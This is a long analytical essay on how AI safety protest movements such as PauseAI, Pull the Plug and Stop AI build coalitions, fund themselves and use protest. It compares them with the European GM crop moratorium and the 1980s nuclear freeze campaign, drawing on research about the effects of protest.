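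Governments acted at about the same time. The EU approved its last GM crop of the decade in October 1998. The following June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they held 30 of the 87 weighted votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent the majority needed for approval. The European Commission could still have approved crops itself, as it had with a GM maize in 1997 over the objections of most governments, but this time it did not. The result was a de facto moratorium, which no law imposed. Campaigners also had allies in office, since Green parties had entered government in France, Italy and Germany.

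After the new rules took effect, the Commission ended the moratorium in May 2004 by approving imports of a GM sweetcorn. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that bans in six countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it accepted that the EU could require approval before sale. The ruling made little difference to farming. In 2018 EU farmers grew about 120,000 hectares of GM crops, nearly all in Spain, while American farmers grew about 75 million. Since 2015 EU governments have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so in at least part of their territory. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed.

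The scientific evidence did not support the campaign's main health claims. In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats, but the Royal Society found his experiment too flawed to support any conclusion. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no good evidence that GM foods were less safe than others. They also compared disease rates in western Europe with those in North America, where people had eaten GM food for twenty years, and found no difference that GM food would explain. Some environmental concerns had more support. British field trials in 2003 found fewer insects and weed seeds among GM beet and oilseed rape, because of the weedkillers farmers used with them. The health claims may also have done harm. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage, citing doubts about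 its safety and fear of losing European export markets. The GM case is good evidence about how coalitions win, but the same methods can work whether or not a coalition's claims are true.

AI campaigners have no equivalent of the supermarkets. A bank that stops using a frontier model usually has to accept a worse tool, and five European governments cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas.

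### What a shared text can hold together

The Five Year Freeze suited so many groups because they all objected to the same product. A halt to GM crops would have kept organic farmers' fields and shoppers' food free of them, at least for a while. A pause on frontier AI would do less for its allies because existing models would stay on sale. An illustrator whose pictures are already in the training data, for example, would gain little.

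One solution is a longer text with something in it for everyone. About forty organisations signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The Congress of Christian Leaders, parents' groups, ControlAI and PauseAI also signed, as did groups with opposing politics, such as the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America.

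The declaration has five themes: keeping humans in charge, preventing concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty and holding AI companies accountable. It repeats the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence's call for a prohibition and also calls for off-switches on powerful systems. A union can sign to protect its members' jobs and a church to protect children, and both then appear as supporters of a ban on superintelligence. But the declaration doesn't call for the general pause on frontier development that PauseAI wants. As a statement of principles, it also leaves lawmakers to decide where to set a limit on computation and who would enforce it.

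Signing the declaration takes an organisation almost no effort. To judge how much the declaration matters, one would have to see whether the teachers' union lobbies on superintelligence bills as well as bills about schools.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is more ambitious. It has its own chief executive and more than fifty member organisations on four continents, and its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. Its programme covers policy, cooperation among middle powers, campaign messages, markets and the design of safe and open AI systems. A programme this broad gives members work to do between crises but also more to disagree about, since someone who wants a pause may not want to help build better AI.

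### Present harms and extinction

The sharpest disagreement in such a coalition is between people who campaign on present harms and people who fear extinction. It became public in March 2023, when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They argued that talk of hypothetical superhuman minds distracted from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They also wanted rules, but ones that made companies open about their training data and accountable for their products.

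Campaigners worried about extinction reply that a company could pay its data workers well, license every picture and still build something it can't control. Both sides have a point, since their concerns call for different remedies even at the same company. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines weaken the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but a coalition also has to divide up speaking slots, staff time and meetings with ministers, and giving more of these to one side can leave less for the other.

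The London march of February 2026 was an attempt to work together anyway. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that there were good points on both sides and no need to play them off against each other. An earlier PauseAI protest had drawn a few dozen people. The march, with Pull the Plug as a partner, drew about 300, or 500 by Pull the Plug's count, which included the assembly afterwards. That is a real gain, but an afternoon's march doesn't force anyone to choose between demands.

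PauseAI US has tried a closer kind of cooperation. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, its founder, Holly Elmore, said the group worked with SAG-AFTRA representatives on the union's own initiatives and tried to add extinction to its concerns, which were mainly about digital copies of performers. Actors may welcome the help and still not see extinction as their issue.

### Data-centre campaigns as allies

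The largest potential ally is the opposition to data centres. By March 2025 Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, had counted 142 local groups in 24 American states. It estimated that projects worth about $18 billion had been blocked and projects worth $46 billion delayed. In 2026 Truthout reported that more than 500 organisations from 47 states had joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition. The two counts cover different things, but that alone can't explain such a large increase. Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent its council more than 96,000 emails.

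One of the clearest victories came in Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. In February 2021 Meta proposed a data centre there on 410 acres of farmland. It would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Officials had negotiated with Meta for two years and kept the company's name out of public records. Residents were as angry about the secrecy as about the size of the project. They organised a petition with local farmers, and in December twenty Extinction Rebellion activists occupied the council building, but the council approved the project.

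The campaigners had also been working in The Hague, because the state owned part of the land. Within months the government had suspended new data centres of this size, and the Senate had held up the land sale. Leefbaar Zeewolde, a party that opposed the project, made big gains in local elections in March 2022, and Meta gave up that July. The Netherlands later restricted data centres above 70 megawatts to two sites.

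Truthout contrasts this with Ireland, where the electricity grid operator stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in 2021 for fear of blackouts. Campaigners had wanted a moratorium, but parliament had not voted for the one the operator imposed. When that moratorium lapsed in December 2025, they had no political victory to defend. The article's author belongs to Social Change Lab, which sides with the campaigners, and a comparison of two countries isn't enough to establish that parliamentary wins generally last longer. Still, a rule is easier to defend if some politicians have already staked their reputations on it.

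None of this was about dangerous AI. In *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, points out that companies can move blocked projects to other states or countries, and that engineers can improve models without more computing power. It also thinks AI could become dangerous before a shortage of data centres slows its development.

Both movements could demand a public register of large data centres without pretending to share each other's fears. The register would show who is behind each data centre and how much power it uses. Zeewolde's residents wanted to know this about the project there, and a government that had to verify an AI treaty would need the same information about every large data centre.

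### PauseAI's federation

PauseAI has chosen a tighter structure than the GM campaign had. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 with an online chat server. For a time about twenty people led it, and different members came to each meeting. Over the winter of 2025–26 a small paid team led by Maxime Fournes took over, overseen by a board and advised by senior volunteers. By mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than fifteen countries. They decide most things for themselves, but they must accept the same mission, public positions and code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name.

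This lets PauseAI grow without losing control of its message, but it also means that one group's mistake can damage all the others. Consumer organisations did not have to answer for Bové's raid on the seed store because they had never shared a name with him. PauseAI already has a version of this problem, since PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach. When the global organisation asked for donations in 2026, one critic objected that nobody could judge it fairly without an account of its history with PauseAI US. PauseAI's staff promised to write one.

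Volunteers do most of the work. In Germany, an experienced volunteer travels to a new city, helps local people advertise and run their first event, and then brings them into a monthly call with other groups. Some groups have ended because their leader moved away, and the national organisation tries to keep a group going when this happens. PauseAI expects most committed members to come through friends, and there is good evidence for this. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Those who went and those who withdrew believed in the cause about equally, but those who went had more ties to other participants.

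Paid staff are useful for jobs that can't wait until volunteers are free, such as answering journalists or coordinating a timetable across fifteen countries. But salaries also make an organisation easier to bankrupt. PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 over three years, or about $200,000 a year. In its 2026 appeal, it said it now needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out its plans, which include new groups in Asia, and $3.5 million to expand in every area. Fournes was more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. He was raising money when he made this forecast, and no AI group has yet had the chance to test one like it.

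According to the appeal, PauseAI's money would run out in October 2026. Fournes later wrote that a large donation should add two months, to about December, and that PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out. The group was still active that autumn. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a volunteer who had put her astrophysics degree on hold helped to organise an emergency protest after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. But public attention did not obviously bring in money. In late November, Vael Gates's *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded and said that donations would be most useful within weeks. Gates founded one such group, and most of the groups wrote their own descriptions in the article, so it is partly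 a request for support. It is unclear whether PauseAI has the money to keep its staff in 2027.

PauseAI's national groups are in different financial positions. *One year of PauseAI UK* said that the global body could pay for the British branch only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI France has its own payroll and more than a hundred paying members. Membership fees make a group less dependent on any one donor, but a hundred members paying €10 a month each would provide only €12,000 a year, which is less than one full-time salary.

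### Whose money to accept

Most groups therefore turn to a few large donors. Around the start of 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. When one donor supplies this much of the money, a change in that donor's views can close a whole category of organisations, whatever their merits.

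Much of the rest comes from people who made their money in AI. One reader found Todd so persuasive that they sold an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to donate. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspects that several of the main donors hold a lot of AI investments. A group that got 60 per cent of its income from such donors would lose 48 per cent of its income if their wealth and giving also fell by 80 per cent. One commenter thought this might not matter much, because funding would be much less valuable after a crash. Some organisers disagree and think a crash is the best time to press weakened companies, so groups should raise the money for it in advance.

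Donors with AI shares also have a conflict of interest. They may want safer AI and still prefer measures that keep their own company in the lead. A campaign could refuse such money, but it might then have no staff. Or it could accept the money, publish each large gift, limit any donor's share of the budget and turn down grants that give the donor a say over its demands. A limit of 25 per cent would at least mean that no single donor could close the campaign by withdrawing.

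### Is the support manufactured?

Opponents of AI regulation often say that donors created the movement. Their main target is effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of whom worry about AI. These opponents say that a few rich people pay for think tanks, fellowships and campaign groups, which are then mistaken for a worried public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI from the safety side, complained in *AI #189* in October 2026 that attacking these ties had become the main way to resist calls for action.

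The GM dispute provides an example of manufactured support. In 1999 The New York Times reported that Monsanto's public relations firm had paid a Baptist church to bus people to a Washington hearing, where they demonstrated in favour of GM food. Onlookers had no way of knowing about the payment.

By that standard, the charge against the AI movement is partly right. Its organisations depend on a small circle of donors, and some policy groups would not exist without them. But paying an organiser's salary is different from paying people to turn up, and about two hundred people a month were applying to volunteer for PauseAI in mid-2026. A budget of $200,000 a year also can't explain why most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI. The reply that campaigners are poor is more convincing for street groups than for the movement as a whole, because super PACs that favour safety rules had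 become a major funding force by October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

Another version of the charge is that AI companies encourage talk of extinction to advertise their products, or to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz answers that companies discourage their employees from discussing the subject, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so that they can speak. This is fair evidence against a marketing plan, but a licensing system could still protect the largest companies from competition, even if everyone who campaigned for it was sincere. Campaigners can answer that objection only in the details of the rule, for example by exempting small developers.

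### How to recognise capture

A coalition's leaflets do not reliably show whether another cause has taken it over, since a group can mention extinction on every page while spending all its time on water permits. A budget that shows staff hours for each demand would be more informative, as would the terms on which its leaders would declare victory. If the leaders end the campaign once a developer offers to cool its data centre without using drinking water, the campaign was about water, even if its founders intended otherwise.

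PauseAI watches for chapters whose messages depart from its core values, and it can withdraw their licence. This protects the central organisation from its chapters, but it would not stop the central organisation from changing course to please a donor. Capture by a donor would probably show up in what a group left out. For example, a group that accepted money from one company's employees might keep criticising the industry but mention that company less often. Outsiders could check this by counting the group's statements about the company before and after the gift.

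Safety campaigners can also do the capturing. If actors joined a campaign to stop studios from copying their faces, and its organisers then asked them to lobby for a treaty on superintelligence, the actors would have the same complaint that safety campaigners make about water. The simplest protection is to let each partner withdraw its name from a demand without leaving the coalition, and to publish which partners have done so.

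## Using protest and mass pressure

Once a coalition has supporters, its leaders have to show politicians how many there are and how much they care. A petition shows numbers with little effort. A march requires more of each person, and a hunger strike shows that a few people care a great deal. In the early 1980s the American campaign for a nuclear freeze collected millions of signatures, filled Central Park and won nearly every public vote on its proposal. It never got the agreement it wanted, and historians still disagree about how much it changed President Reagan's policy.

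### The nuclear freeze

In the late 1970s Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, was giving talks to American peace groups and thought they needed a common, attainable goal. Several wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told a meeting of activists in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. Four groups published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. It asked the two governments for a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft that would carry them. Each side could verify the other's compliance. Forsberg explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people.

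She and a fellow activist planned to win over the peace groups, then churches, unions and professional bodies, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. Before then, enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put a freeze question on the ballot in November 1980, and it passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Reagan for president, according to Henry Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. The campaign set up its headquarters in St. Louis, well away from the east-coast peace movement, to keep the support of voters like these.

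The campaign then grew, partly because the Reagan administration began a large nuclear build-up and some of its officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in Congress. On 12 June, nearly a million people, by Wittner's figure, rallied in New York in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. The campaign also delivered more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. The day before the rally, the Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) reported that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had rejected the freeze and endorsed Reagan's own proposal for arms talks.

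That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, which was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* counts 28 ballots that November, with 25 wins, but by either count the campaign won about nine times in ten.

Congress was harder to win. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 for a substitute that put arms reductions before any freeze, as Reagan wanted. In May 1983, after Democrats had gained seats, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The debate had taken 42 hours over six days, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Opponents used the time to add amendments, including one that would end the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree on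 reductions within a set period. The resolution had no legal force, and both sides claimed victory. In October 1983 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside Kennedy's version.

The House could dilute the freeze partly because the campaign had never settled its details. The National Academies point out that nobody had written an authoritative version of the proposal, which left open what to do about aircraft that can carry both nuclear and ordinary bombs. A vote for the freeze committed members of Congress to nothing, and some also voted for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In December 1983 the campaign tried to end this by asking Congress to cut off money for missile tests and deployment, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. Members could no longer back both the freeze and new missiles, and support for the freeze in Congress shrank.

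The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states. News coverage had already declined, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group. Maar blames politicians who used the popular word "freeze" while weakening the policy, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which gave worried voters another hope of safety. Public support for the freeze averaged 72 per cent in five polls in 1983, almost the same as the year before, but too few supporters chose a candidate on that issue in 1984.

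### Did it move Reagan?

The best evidence that the freeze campaign mattered comes from the officials who tried to stop it. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies that worked against the freeze for about a year. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, McFarlane recalled ordering each member to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. Maar found White House memos from 1982 in which one aide recommended borrowing the word "freeze" to win the propaganda battle and another warned that the issue could crowd out everything except jobs. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

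Reagan's rhetoric also changed. In April 1982, a month after the freeze reached Congress, he declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The freeze campaign could press him through Congress, which controlled funding for new weapons. McFarlane told Wittner that the administration needed a credible arms control policy to win political support for funding the MX missile. Talks on long-range weapons opened in June 1982. In 1984, Reagan's re-election strategists still regarded public fear of nuclear war as a serious weakness for him, and he adopted a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow that year.

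The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reached a narrower conclusion than Wittner. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) sums up his research on three waves of American protest. Knopf, who says he joined the protests as a student, found that protest could put arms control on the agenda but had little influence on the terms once serious negotiations began. The freeze campaign made the Reagan administration begin talks with the Soviets earlier than it had intended, but the campaign's own proposal was never adopted. His statistical study of the Cold War, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control.

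The case against the campaign's influence is strongest for the treaty of December 1987, in which Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had first proposed removing such missiles from Europe in November 1981, before the freeze reached Congress. He and his officials later linked that offer to protests in western Europe, and some of them expected Moscow to refuse it. In late 1983, with European protests near their height, the United States deployed its new missiles anyway and the Soviet negotiators walked out. The breakthrough came after Gorbachev took power in 1985. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also cover the Strategic Defense Initiative. By then the American freeze campaign had faded.

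Some historians also think Reagan needed little persuading. Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson portray him as having long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar criticises this view for neglecting domestic politics. George Bush gave the credit to American military strength. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Reagan and Bush shaped the reductions in long-range weapons to support American military superiority.

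Wittner replies that the protests also influenced Gorbachev, who met Western activists and told the Soviet leadership in 1987 that his concession would respond to world public opinion. The protests may have influenced him, but he also had reason to describe the concession as popular if he wanted his colleagues to accept it. The weak Soviet economy also gave him good reason to cut military spending. Wittner's interviews with American officials have to be read with similar caution, because the officials were recalling events more than a decade old. The 1982 memos were written at the time, and they show that the White House was worried enough to change its language and its timetable.

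The freeze campaign therefore probably helped bring about earlier talks, but it deserves much less credit for the 1987 treaty. Harrison estimated that protest added 20 to 40 percentage points to the chance of Reagan's change of course. That estimate seems reasonable for the decision to negotiate but too high for the treaty, which needed a willing Soviet leader. The treaty didn't freeze the arms race either, since both countries kept testing and building other nuclear weapons.

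### Measuring the effect of a protest

Historians can't observe what would have happened in 1982 without the march. Comparing many protests raises a different problem, because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. If a town with a large rally later votes for the protesters' party, the rally may have changed minds or may only have reflected what people already thought.

Some researchers use the weather to get round this problem. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains on a particular day has nothing to do with local politics. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and three other economists, uses rainfall to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. It compares counties where it rained that day with counties that had a similar chance of rain but stayed dry.

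If dry counties averaged 100 more protesters than rainy ones and 1,000 more Republican votes in the later election, the estimate would be ten extra votes for each extra protester. The economists' actual estimates ranged from about seven to fourteen extra Republican votes per protester in the 2010 congressional elections. Members of Congress from places with larger rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards. Good weather on the first day led to stronger local groups, which may explain why one afternoon of protest had a lasting effect.

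This method assumes that rain affects the vote only by changing attendance. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has catalogued nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could invalidate such a study. Rain also falls over whole regions at once, so a thousand counties provide fewer than a thousand independent tests. The figure of seven to fourteen votes may not apply to other movements, because the Tea Party had a sympathetic television network and a major party ready to take up its cause.

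Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy used the weather on the first Earth Day, in April 1970, to study the event's long-term effects. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, they found that people in places with unusually bad weather that day were less supportive of environmental protection ten to twenty years later, especially if they had been of school age in 1970. Those places also later had more carbon monoxide in the air. A day of school events could plausibly have influenced children for decades. The link to air quality requires many more steps, and any other difference between rainy and dry places could interfere with any of them.

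Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 and separated peaceful protests from those in which protesters used violence. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near peaceful protests. Using rainfall in the days after Martin Luther King's murder, when riots broke out in many cities, Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 election. The upper estimate is about five times the lower one, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The Republican candidate, Richard Nixon, won the popular vote by less than one percentage point. Wasow also found that peaceful protests drew the most sympathetic coverage when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, but organisers cannot ethically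 plan for such attacks.

### The radical flank

A movement usually contains both moderate and more radical groups. The radical flank effect is how much the radicals' actions change support for the moderates. The effect is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if people come to dislike the whole movement.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Their two online experiments, published in 2022, involved 2,772 people and covered animal rights and climate change. Participants read about a moderate group alongside another group whose tactics and aims varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more, although its description had not changed. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect. Participants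 only read short descriptions of the groups, so the experiments don't show how people react when a protest holds them up in traffic or a hostile newspaper tells them the groups are all the same.

For a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events in those weeks could explain part of the change. Two of the researchers worked for Social Change Lab, which is sympathetic to protest movements.

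Cathy Rogers gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021. The group was very unpopular, but Social Change Lab's research credits it with raising the profile of home insulation, after which moderate groups made progress on policy.

The most realistic experiment so far, reported in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used real news articles. Vandeweerdt and her co-author collected every mainstream British news article they could find about disruptive environmental protests from a two-year period. They picked 100, favouring those with more readers, and showed each to about 26 people. They then compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing.

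| Measure | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top national problem | 13% | +13 points |
| Supports three environmental policies on average | 47% | +3 points |
| Sees themselves as an environmentalist | 54% | −5 points |
| Concern about climate change | Not given | None measurable |
| Intention to act | Not given | None measurable |

The large rise in salience is the least surprising result, since people who have just read about the environment are likely to mention it. The rise in policy support matters more, but it is less certain because chance alone could shift a simple comparison of groups this size by about four points. The fall in the share of people calling themselves environmentalists may mean only that people didn't want to be like the protesters. The researchers lean towards thinking the protests helped. When they asked twelve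 colleagues whether policy support or identity mattered more, six chose policy support, one chose identity and five thought it was too close to call. The results are preliminary, and nobody knows how long such effects last or whether they add up as people read more articles.

These studies suggest that peaceful disruption usually gets an issue noticed and seldom turns people against the policy protesters want, even when they dislike the protesters. The findings are less encouraging for AI campaigners than for climate campaigners. Most British people had heard of Friends of the Earth long before Just Stop Oil existed and could tell the two apart, but few could explain how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, so they might not see one as more reasonable than the other.

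### Why 3.5 per cent is not a target

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan compiled a list of more than 300 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. No campaign on the list failed if at least that share of the population actively took part at the campaign's peak. That share would be about 2.4 million people in Britain today and about 12 million in the United States.

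The campaigns on that list were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. Crowds that large can succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot, civil servants stop working and the ruler can no longer govern. But an elected government facing demands for an AI law can ignore an enormous march and carry on governing, or it can pass the law after a few meetings if no powerful group objects. A protest by 12 million Americans also could not make China accept a treaty.

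The 3.5 per cent figure is also an unreliable description of past campaigns. Very few reached it, and those that did probably already had support throughout society, so large crowds may have been a sign of coming victory more than its cause. Chenoweth later identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and warned against treating the figure as a guarantee.

The New York march of 1982 involved about 0.4 per cent of Americans, an eighth of the supposed threshold. The freeze campaign still influenced the government, but its main weakness was in the Senate, where a larger crowd in New York might have changed few votes. A campaign that wants a law would do better to count the legislators it still needs and the voters in their districts who might persuade them.

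### AI protests up to late 2026

In September 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligent AI. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for thirty days, and Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week. Trazzi told Transformer that he had been frustrated by a short PauseAI protest and thought companies respond only to people who come back every day and are annoying. Climate hunger strikers have usually made demands of governments, but these strikers addressed the companies. Neither company stopped developing AI.

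The strikes did help to make Trazzi an organiser. In March 2026 his group, Stop the AI Race, led nearly 200 people from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, according to Futurism. The protesters, Reichstadter among them, wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit publicly to a pause. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

In February 2026, about 300 people joined PauseAI and Pull the Plug in London and marched from one company's office to the next. On 21 November, PauseAI UK took its case to the government, leading hundreds of people from the BBC to Downing Street (News, *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns*, 2026). The placards were also more uniform than in February. Several warned of extinction or told companies not to build artificial general intelligence, and the three marchers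 quoted by Yeni Şafak all talked about the danger to humanity.

Pull the Plug was organising its own London march for 5 December. Its *Let People Control AI* invites people worried about surveillance, misinformation, copyright and data centres, and asks for democratic oversight and regulation. The two groups, partners in February, were now calling people to march separately, two weeks apart and with different messages, so neither march would show politicians the movement's full size. They may simply have wanted two marches.

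Pull the Plug also disrupts events. In September one of its members stood on a chair at a London AI conference and told the panel that, at best, the men in charge of the technology were incompetent. Staff removed her after she asked where the regulation was and whether anyone had been given a vote, according to Mynet's *Yapay zeka etkinliğinde salon bir anda karıştı! "İnsanlardan çalıyor" diye haykırdı*. A clip of the speech got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Soon afterwards, four activists planned to disrupt a dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender, had never done anything like it. The Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, which carried an account of the action, puts the group's membership at about 300 and says an anonymous donor from the AI industry supports it.

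One speech drew 153,000 likes, a remarkable number for a group of 300 people. But liking a post takes no effort, and the conference went on. In October, protesters in Berlin interrupted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because his company's chips had been found in Russian drones. He told them, "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote," as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang*.

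The AI protests have been much smaller than those of the nuclear freeze campaign. The freeze march in New York drew about one American in 230, while the London AI march of February 2026 drew about one Briton in 230,000. If each London marcher had shifted seven to fourteen votes, as in the Tea Party study, the march would have shifted 2,100 to 4,200 votes in total. Nearly 29 million people voted in the last UK general election.

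The comparison is a little unfair because the freeze was at its peak and the AI movement is still growing. Forsberg's proposal drew almost no attention when it came out in April 1980. But the New York march came only 26 months later, while PauseAI had been campaigning for more than three years by late 2026. Forsberg could also rely on churches and peace groups with members in every state, and on a public that had known about nuclear weapons for 35 years. Sign-ups to AI groups jumped after the incidents of summer 2026, so growth may speed up.

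The closest AI equivalent to the nuclear freeze referendums is the series of local votes against data centres in November 2026, which campaigners won at an even higher rate. But in those votes people were deciding about buildings rather than AI policy. The freeze campaign had written its own question, so a vote for it was a vote for what Forsberg wanted, even if the wording was loose, and officials in Washington understood it that way.

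### Nonviolence and threats

AI groups disagree about which protest tactics are acceptable. PauseAI forbids the peaceful lawbreaking that Stop AI practises, and Pull the Plug, which calls itself nonviolent, advocates direct action. Their rules differ most on peaceful acts that are usually illegal, such as sitting in a company's doorway. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. Formosa Deportiva reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for direct action against AI.

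Other people have turned to violence and vandalism. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and someone else fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for a data centre. In September vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, expects more attacks if governments don't respond to demands for accountability.

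The movement had its first serious test in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat. The person alleged to have made it was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Transformer reported that Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence. Stop AI had to distance itself from one of its own members. PauseAI had no such connection, but it evidently expected the public to associate it with the threat.

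Maxime Fournes of PauseAI objects to peaceful lawbreaking too. He calls direct action such as gluing oneself to a road "extremely counterproductive", because it would let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. Wasow's findings suggest that violence can set a movement back. But neither Ostarek's survey nor the newspaper trial found that peaceful disruption reduced support for moderate groups or their policies, which is mild evidence against Fournes's view. He may still be right about his own movement, because PauseAI is much less well known than Friends of the Earth and people would find it harder to distinguish from disruptive groups.

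The freeze campaign faced the same tactic even though there had been no violence. Reagan accused it of serving foreign agents, but a congressional committee chairman and then an FBI report contradicted him. AI groups can't count on an official investigation to clear them. They can publish their rules, train participants and tell the police about threats, so that after an attack a reporter can check what they did before it.

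## Winning legislation and surviving elections

About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. By the end of that year the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the strictest air pollution law in its history. President Nixon had signed one of the most important environmental laws before Earth Day, and others were already in progress, although campaigners often credit the crowds with producing these laws.

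### The environmental laws of 1969 to 1972

On 28 January 1969 an oil well blew out beneath a Union Oil platform about six miles off Santa Barbara, California. Federal officials had let the company use less protective casing in the well than their own rules required. At least three million gallons of crude oil leaked, and television viewers watched volunteers trying to clean dying seabirds.

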